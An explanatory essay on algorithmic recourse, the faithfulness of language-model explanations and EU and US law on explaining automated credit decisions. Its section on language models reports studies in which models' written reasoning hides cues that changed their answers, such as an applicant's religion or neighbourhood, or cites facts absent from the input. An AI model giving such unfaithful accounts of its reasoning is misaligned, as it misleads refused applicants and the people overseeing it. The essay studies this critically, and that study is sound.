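- Improvement-focused recourse: *P*(she is qualified | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

Here *x* is the borrower's present inputs and *t* is the probability of success the method must reach. The expression do(*a*) means that she carries out the action and its consequences follow, including any effect on other inputs. Causal recourse would therefore account for the years of employment she loses by moving, but it could still recommend automatic posting, which only improvement-focused recourse rules out.

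### Whether the advice still works later

A person may need months or years to follow advice, and by then the institution may have updated its model. König and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining a model made earlier advice invalid, sometimes even when the data hadn't changed. They add that advice can also stop working because people follow it. If many applicants install the posting tool, activity on GitHub stops indicating skill, the next version of the model gives it no weight, and the company rejects them again. König and colleagues proved that advice can fail in this way when it targets effects of being qualified, or when such effects influence which action the method recommends. In their experiments, standard counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed after the model was refitted, while improvement-focused recourse kept working in a wide range of settings.

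Advice can also stop working when the model stays the same, because people's circumstances change. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, added artificial trends, such as fluctuating incomes, to three datasets and calculated how often advice would still succeed if people acted on it later. The table compares a version of Wachter and colleagues' method, adjusted to tolerate small errors, with a new method that forecasts the trends.

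| Dataset | Standard advice, step 50 | Standard advice, step 100 | Forecasting method, step 50 | Forecasting method, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (loan approval) | 99% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 43% | 100% | 78% |
| Loan (loan approval) | 92% | 13% | 82% | 72% |

Causal knowledge alone didn't solve the problem. On the Loan dataset, causal methods that ignored time succeeded in only 7 to 39 percent of cases by step 100. The forecasting method did much better, but its results varied widely between runs. The size of these effects depends on the trends that De Toni and colleagues chose to simulate. Banks have records of real people who reapplied, but they rarely share them, so outsiders don't know how often real advice becomes outdated.

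Nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they describe the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The woman who reduces her debts to the average scores exactly 50, and if the lender raises its requirement by one point, it will refuse her again. An average income would give her five points to spare.

An institution could remove this risk by honouring its original recommendations. Wachter and colleagues suggest judging each person by the model that first refused them, or promising by contract to approve anyone who makes the recommended changes in time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add a rule from European criminal law, which applies the old law or the new one, whichever is milder. Under such promises, a lender that advises people to close a credit card and later finds that this has no bearing on repayment would have to lend to some people it now expects to default.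 The prospect of those losses would give it a good reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay.

### Advice and power

Pamuk objects to counterfactual advice even when it is correct. She accepts that it increases what people can do, but argues that it also increases the institution's power over them. People learn what to change but not why the change matters, so they can't evaluate the advice and have to take it on authority. If they badly need the outcome, they have little choice but to obey. Someone else also chooses which advice they get. Choosing what that person thinks is best for them is paternalistic, and choosing by a technical measure such as distance may ignore their interests.

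Pamuk's example is child protection, where some American agencies already use software like Allegheny County's screening tool. She imagines these systems telling parents what they must do to keep a child or get one back. Some instructions might be easy, such as arriving on time for appointments or keeping the house clean. Others might require parents to stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move home. Parents would follow them out of fear of losing a child, perhaps without seeing how they would make the child safer. Most of these parents would be poor, because poor families come into contact with these agencies most often.

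Social workers already give parents instructions like these. Pamuk thinks software would be worse, because parents can argue with a social worker and are more likely to understand her reasons. She also thinks people who comply make the system more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. The claim about accuracy is doubtful, because König and colleagues report a finding that advice typically makes even the best possible model less accurate. Their own GitHub example shows how compliance can destroy a pattern a model relied on.

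The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that people can gain power by submitting to someone else's direction, which he calls empowering subjection. Pamuk replies that "empowering subjection is still subjection". That is true, but withholding advice wouldn't free the parents. The agency could still take their child, and they would have to guess what it wanted. A parent who guesses wrong may move home for nothing, or fail to do the one thing that would have helped. Josef K. never learned the charge or the rules, and his ignorance didn't limit the court's power over him.

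Advice extends an agency's power in one way, by giving it a say in how people drink, clean and spend their time. This is easier to defend when the recommended change protects the child. If software advises a mother to be punctual only because parents who miss appointments tend to have higher risk scores, she could reorganise her working week without making her child any safer. She would be better off without that advice unless the agency promised to act on her compliance, in which case it might return a child to a dangerous home.

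Most of Pamuk's complaints concern advice given without reasons or alternatives. A caseworker could explain why a change matters, offer the parents several ways to meet the same concern, and go back to the agency if none suited the family. The parents would still depend on the agency, but they could argue with it. A borrower choosing between a higher income and lower debts has less at stake than the parents and needs less help, but the lender should still tell her about both options, give the reason for each, and say how long the offer stands.

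## Explanations written by language models

A language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. Given a loan application, it can return a decision and a paragraph of reasons, such as that the applicant's debts are high for her income and her savings wouldn't last through a bad year. She can understand these reasons without knowing what a baseline is, and she can argue with them. They seem to be the reason explanation that attributions and counterfactuals don't provide. But they will help her contest the decision only if they are related to how the model reached it.

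### Reasons written before and after the answer

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, using everything it has written so far as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to thinking out loud. A rationale that someone requests after the model has answered can't have influenced that answer.

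Neither a chain of thought nor a rationale written after the answer has to describe what determined that answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people judge a chain of thought by its final answer, which a model can reach without following the written steps. A rationale written afterwards only has to resemble the explanations people give.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) gives the example of a model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. The model wrongly writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 instead and gets the correct total of 30. Following the written steps would give 33. In another example, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered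 12. Barez and colleagues think such gaps between the written steps and the model's actual calculations are hard to avoid because a model does many calculations at once, often with several routes to the same answer, while prose can follow only one line of thought.

An explanation can leave out a factor that influenced the answer or cite one that didn't. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the first fault incompleteness and the second unsoundness. Both could harm a refused applicant, who may spend months working on a problem that didn't affect the decision and never learn about the one that did.

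### The hint test

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of such explanations in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In the prompt's multiple-choice examples, they always put the correct answer in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

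Those models didn't have the training in long reasoning that later ones received. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two models that had it in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail wasn't a sign that an explanation was honest.

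Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These percentages also depend on the test and on how responses are classified. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59 percent in a different study, and Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

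Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a text can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Still, this result matters more to applicants than the previous one, because a lender would probably send them something based on the final answer. Users of several leading commercial models now see only a summary of the reasoning, so the lender may never see the full version either.

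Models are also less likely to mention a hint that arrives in a document. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with clues to a person's preferences, such as their politics. Every model was less likely to mention in its reasoning the decision to tailor an answer when the clue came from a file or message the system had fetched than when the user supplied it directly. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. The clues were about the user rather than a loan applicant, but a lender's system would also take most of its facts from documents.

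An applicant could ask the model directly whether her neighbourhood counted, but the answer may be unreliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models which hardly ever mentioned hints unprompted acknowledged them when asked, but that instructions to report hints also led models to report hints that weren't there.

### Loans, mortgages and diagnoses

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, adapted the test to decisions about loans, job interviews and university places. They had a language model suggest facts that might sway a decision and write pairs of applications that differed in one such fact. In one pair, the finances were identical and a single added sentence gave the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other. Its reasoning for the rejection described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable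 concern, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Neither explanation cited religion.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. The difference in approval rates is good evidence that religion affected some decisions, but it doesn't show which ones. A single changed decision proves little, because the model can give different answers to the same application on different runs.

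The test is lenient in that it counts a fact as disclosed even if the reasoning dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast seemed the most transparent of the seven models, partly because it often mentioned applicants' demographic details. In loan cases, it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect a decision, calling it irrelevant would mislead the applicant more than leaving it out.

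Models also cite information that is missing from their input. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications, each in two versions with the same finances but different neighbourhoods. One of the models had extra training in finance. When it refused both versions of applications from mostly Black areas of Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6 percent of the originals and 45.9 percent of the versions moved to a mostly white area. The applications contained no information about credit history, so checking a credit file would not help an applicant who was given this reason.

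Instructions to be fair sometimes made the reasons vaguer. Agarwal and colleagues told one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comply with the law against credit discrimination. It then gave "Other", a reason nobody can contest, in 68.1 percent of refusals for Black areas of Illinois, compared with 41.7 percent for the same applicants in white areas. The models tested are much smaller than those a lender would probably use. They also had to decide without facts that underwriters normally see, which may have made them more likely to invent some. The results are therefore better evidence that these problems can occur than of how often they occur.

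In medicine, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models and found that few of the steps in their written reasoning were individually necessary for the answer. Removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. Physicians saw some differences in quality between the models' explanations, but lay participants rated them all about equally good. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. This may be because a model with several routes to the right answer can still reach it when researchers remove a fact it cited. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that its explanations are faithful.

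### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation leaves things out. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80 percent of the explanations failed. They then replaced the written reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected it. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60 percent in one.

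The models also answered each question many times. In 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90 percent of cases, which suggests that it had often left the hint out for brevity. The other two stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting.

This is a fair criticism of the claim that chains of thought explain nothing, but it does little to help applicants. An applicant receives only one letter from the lender, so she doesn't benefit if her neighbourhood would have appeared only in the fifteenth draft.

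They found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning. In the loan case, the sentence about religion may have led the model to describe the debts as alarming, and that description may then have led to the refusal. If so, the stated reason was a cause of the decision. It would still mislead the applicant, because she would try to reduce her debts when the model would have accepted the same debts if only the sentence about religion had been different.

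Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They also accept that on hard problems a model may need the written steps to reach an answer, in which case the steps are part of the calculation. Loan decisions probably don't require such steps, because a model can output "refuse" without writing anything first, so its written reasoning could have little effect on the decision. Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought, which can help people monitor a system, but they want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it and report the result.

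### Tracing the computation

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its written explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that finds features, which are patterns of internal activity corresponding to recognisable concepts, and maps how they affect one another. Researchers can then change a feature to test the map. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. This change is much better evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step than a written explanation saying it did.

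The method also revealed a false explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the total and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. The researchers also found that, on a harder problem with a hint about the answer, the model worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

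Tracing can't yet do much for a person refused a loan. Anthropic said in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for prompts of a few dozen words, while a loan file can run to many pages. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a commercial model may not have. And because tracing captures only part of the computation, finding no sign of the applicant's ethnicity in the results wouldn't show that it had no effect.

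Newer methods try to automate the work. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, track a model's internal activity as it writes each word and train a second program to recognise when the reasoning is becoming unfaithful. A lender could use a similar program to decide which explanations to withhold. Other tools translate internal states into prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that developers judge these descriptions by whether a program can reconstruct the state from them, a test that a description can pass without explaining anything.

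For now, an applicant who suspects that her neighbourhood counted against her would learn more if the lender reran her application a few hundred times with a different neighbourhood than if she read a language model's explanation of the decision.

### Rationales that did not cause the decision

People also invent reasons, which is partly why Zerilli and colleagues objected to holding machines to a higher standard. Barez and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the hemisphere that controls speech gave explanations for actions the other had started, even though it had no access to the real cause.

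Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard than people. First, people's explanations in critical fields can be checked against documents and other evidence, while models' explanations often go unchecked. Second, training can teach a model to leave its real objectives out of its written reasoning, which doesn't normally happen to people. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals, whereas inspecting a person's thoughts at will would be wrong. The first reason supports checking models' explanations more than it supports a different standard, since many loan officers' reasons also go unchecked. The second is stronger, because a developer can retrain a model until its explanations look good, and every lender using that model would get the same polished reasons.

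A rationale that didn't cause a decision can still justify it. The schoolbook method is a false account of how the model added 36 and 59, but it proves that the answer is 95. Barez and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which a model reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook reasoning. A doctor can compare that reasoning with the patient's symptoms and test results. If they support it, she has a good reason to accept the diagnosis, however the model reached it.

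In both cases the reasons are enough to settle the question, and someone can check them without trusting the model. The debt ratio in the religion case isn't enough by itself, because it appeared in arguments for both approval and refusal. It could justify a decision if the lender applied a rule to all applicants, such as refusing everyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income. The lender could then show the applicant the rule and her own figures. If the lender approved other people with the same ratio, she could fairly object that the stated reason wasn't enough to refuse them, even if refusing her was defensible.

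A loan officer can also adopt the model's rationale. If she checks the facts, thinks the reasons are good and refuses the loan because of them, they are the real reasons for her decision. This works only if she would reject a bad rationale. She may not, given that the lay participants rated all the medical explanations about equally good. The model may also have influenced which applications she examined with suspicion.

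A lender could avoid many of these problems by deciding with written rules and using a language model only to put the result into words. Staff could then check each letter against the rules. But *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and give the recipient no recourse. For example, an applicant might earn too little and owe too much, when either is enough for a refusal. A letter that mentioned only her income would be true, but if she found a better-paid job and applied again, the lender would still refuse her because of her debt.

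## What the law requires

A lender in the European Union that automatically rejects a loan applicant must explain how it used the applicant's data, and an American lender must give its main reasons for a rejection. Neither has to show that its rule for deciding is a good one. The European duty took almost a decade to establish because the articles of the GDPR do not state it plainly.

### The wording of the GDPR

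Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

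Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. The company must provide this information unprompted when it obtains someone's data (Articles 13 and 14), and the person can ask for it later (Article 15).

The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, in a list of safeguards. Recitals are the numbered notes at the front of the regulation. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

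### The dispute over the wording

When Goodman and Flaxman said in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation, they relied on its phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out, for instance, whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

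Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi objected that the only clause about explaining a decision is in a recital, which has no binding force. An earlier draft from the European Parliament had put it in the binding text, so legislators apparently moved it on purpose. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so "the logic involved" can only mean how a system works in general. They read the same words in Article 15 the same way. On this reading, an applicant refused a loan could learn that the lender considers income and debts, but not how her own income and debts affected her score.

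Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it. They wanted courts to require at least enough information for people to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are so clearly distinct, since anyone with a full account of a system can apply it to one person's data and work out how it reached that person's result.

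The argument from identical wording has since become somewhat weaker. *Right to explanation*, a blog post about the EU's newer law on AI, points out that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in a case about the Austrian postal service that Article 15, unlike Articles 13 and 14, gives people a genuine right of access.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy their scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency has to explain a decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after the German agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers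 made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed OQ the information. The lender had made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA knew but hadn't made the decision. To close this gap, the judges held that calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low.

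A score that meets this condition is unlawful, even if no one complains, unless one of the three exceptions applies. Verfassungsblog (2023) considers this step the less certain part of the judgment and notes that it rests on the German court's account of how lenders behave.

The right to an explanation therefore depends largely on how lenders use a score. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60 after its staff have read each file. Applicants to the first bank can probably demand an explanation from the agency, but applicants to the second probably can't, even though the score may have been decisive in many of their cases too. They also can't easily find out which kind of bank they applied to.

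The judges also did not settle whether the law requires an explanation or what one must contain. They drew on Recital 71 to list the safeguards for people facing automated decisions, but left out the explanation it includes and mentioned only human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view and a chance to challenge the decision.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A case decided in February 2025 concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reports that the agency told her only that it had used certain socio-demographic data and weighted them equally.

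In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough. CK then had to get the ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet should actually hand over. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* lists what the Vienna court had in mind:

- the data behind each factor in the score
- the formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value
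- other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after

Before ordering any of this, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires. The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company must describe these so the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

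Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this standard, because neither would be "sufficiently concise and intelligible", as quoted in Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025). The CJEU also held that a company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated.

The judges' reasoning is close to what Selbst and Powles had proposed. People need the information to use their right to contest the decision, because they can't contest a decision they don't understand. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22 contains no right to explanation, but the judges found one in Article 15.

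The ruling gives people a right to know how the company used their data, which is less than Vredenburgh thinks they are owed. An agency could probably satisfy the ruling by telling a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, without saying why that should matter.

### Which explanation satisfies the ruling

Some post-hoc explanations may not meet the "actually applied" standard. If a lender explains a complex model with simpler rules, any applicant whose case doesn't fit those rules is given principles that the lender didn't apply to them. A counterfactual avoids this problem if the lender checks it by running the real model. But most refusals have many true counterfactuals, and the judges didn't say who should choose among them.

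The choice matters because the most convenient counterfactual may be useless for the purpose the judges had in mind. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a counterfactual gives someone grounds for a challenge when changing only a feature that the decision-maker should not have used, such as ethnicity, reliably changes the decision. A letter saying that a higher income would have been enough gives no such grounds. The number of counterfactuals needed to rule out every improper influence also grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. Ten features can change in 1,023 combinations, which is too many for a company to list in a letter.

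According to Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI and automated decisions* (2025), it remains unclear how much difficulty the ruling creates for companies with black-box models. Further cases may clarify this. The campaign group noyb has complained to the Swedish data protection authority about how Swedbank answered a request to explain its mortgage rates.

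### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued, as SCHUFA had, that its methods were trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that national law can't settle this conflict in advance. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to information about other people, including the scores that the Vienna court wanted CK to have.

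*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* welcomes this as a first step, but says consumers still have no direct claim to the weights. Data Protection Report asks whether authorities and courts have the expertise to assess what they receive. Even so, the procedure goes further than an explanation alone, because an independent party can compare the company's account with the formula.

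Enforcing the right through the courts is also slow. CK won in Austria in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the ruling entitled her to. Few people would litigate that long over €10 a month, so the quality of most companies' explanations will depend on regulators. Some regulators do act. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give refused credit-card applicants proper reasons.

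### Article 86 of the AI Act

The applicants at the bank whose staff read every file may have a stronger claim to an explanation under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies when a decision has legal effects on someone, or affects them about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

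The organisation that uses an AI system must answer requests for an explanation, even if it didn't build the system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for these organisations, says the developer is responsible for supplying instructions that contain the information they need. When a bank buys its credit scores, this is more convenient for the applicant than the SCHUFA ruling because she can ask the bank she dealt with.

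Article 86 applies to systems listed in an annex to the Act, which includes those used for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. It has several limits:

- It doesn't cover safety systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply.
- The annex leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose bank freezes her account because of a fraud score can't rely on it.
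- EU or national law can create further exceptions.
- It applies only as far as no other EU law already gives people the same right.

*Right to explanation* argues that Article 86 of the AI Act adds little to the GDPR, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to explanation. That seems right for fully automated decisions since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. But many lenders and employers keep a person involved, and for their decisions Article 86 may provide the only right to explanation in EU law.

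The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, although that averaging did more harm than many systems that learn from data.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. An amending law published on 24 July changed part of that timetable and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems of the kind listed in the annex until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment delayed only particular duties and categories of system and kept the general date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

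The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. On a literal reading, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

A company that didn't want to answer could still reasonably argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any system yet. The article that defines high-risk systems is itself in Chapter III, and if it doesn't apply until December 2027, no system in the annex counts as high-risk before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in the annex, and that legislators who wanted to delay her right could have said so. Her reading fits the text better, but the company's makes practical sense. The developer's duty to supply instructions is also in Chapter III, so on her reading a bank might have to explain a system before anyone has to tell the bank how it works.

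The CJEU may have to settle this. Data Protection Report notes that the first question any national court sent the CJEU about the AI Act concerned this kind of explanation.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a bill that would loosen Article 22 by letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the bill would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

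National governments seem unconvinced by the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. In February 2026 the country chairing their negotiations circulated a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which appears to drop those changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft was only a basis for discussion, and the European Parliament also has to agree. In spring 2026 both institutions were still considering the bill, and the present Article 22 applies until they adopt a new one.

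The Commission's version would make more automated decisions lawful. It wouldn't obviously remove the duty to explain them, since the CJEU based that duty on Article 15.

### American credit notices

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so nobody has to argue about whether the decision was solely automated.

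The reasons a lender gives can be very short. Official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against them. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a European lender would have to say more, because the applicant must be able to understand how the lender used that fact.

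The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason wasn't listed. Both are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, where most of the documents were withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

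The withdrawal has limited effect because the circulars explained how the agency understood an existing duty. That duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which remain in force. The commentary is not on the list of withdrawn documents. A refused borrower can still sue a lender whose reasons are vague or false, but she has lost a clear official statement that complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty, and perhaps an agency willing to act on it.

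Job applicants are worse off. On the same day, the CFPB withdrew a 2024 circular that applied the law on credit reports to the background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy. An applicant who, like Kyle Behm, is rejected because of a test the employer bought has no general federal right to be told why.

France has a different rule for public bodies. If an authority used an algorithm in a decision about someone, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. The rule also covers decisions in which officials took part. With some exceptions for secrecy, a French citizen can get details from the tax office that CK couldn't get directly from Dun & Bradstreet.

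### Teachers in Houston and a defendant in Wisconsin

A person can receive an explanation and still be unable to prove that a decision was wrong. American courts treated this problem differently in two cases about secret commercial formulas.

Houston's school district, like Washington's, used value-added scores in decisions about dismissing teachers. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret. Teachers could read general accounts of the method, but when they sued, their expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the limited material SAS let him see. The district admitted that scores might be wrong because of bad data or faulty code. It also wouldn't correct a single teacher's score, because that would have meant recalculating everybody's.

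In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that teachers could take to trial their claim that the district's use of scores from SAS, a software company, denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The teachers had no meaningful way to check the scores, which could lead to their dismissal. The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He said that a public body should stop using a secret formula for such decisions if it is incompatible with a fair procedure, and that the company can keep the formula secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

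A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the report's accuracy because its maker wouldn't reveal how it weighted his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court rejected the argument, noting that the score used his own answers and his public record, and that he could check both. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores weren't decisive. It also required reports to warn that the method is secret and that its fairness to minorities has been questioned.

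The weight given to the score probably explains much of the difference. Houston used its scores as grounds for dismissing teachers, while the Wisconsin judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That reasoning is convenient for courts because a judge can nearly always name other reasons, and Loomis had no way to show that the score had affected his sentence. He could check his answers for errors, but that couldn't reveal a mistake in the formula.

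### Whether evidence matters more than explanation

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people who want to overturn a decision need evidence more than an explanation. He defines evidence as the means to check the data, compare one's treatment with other people's, or test how the system responds to different inputs. He collected 168 court and regulatory disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how well the organisation had explained itself, whether the challengers had access to evidence, and who won. A win could be a judgment, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table leaves out ongoing cases.

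| Explanation given | Won with access to evidence | Won without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Among people with access, those who received no explanation won as often as those who received a detailed one. The only win without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

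Stewart accepts that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. More evidence also might not have changed the outcome in five of the cases he lists as lost without access. In three of them, Uber and Lyft drivers had signed arbitration agreements, and in the other two a regulator took no action on a complaint.

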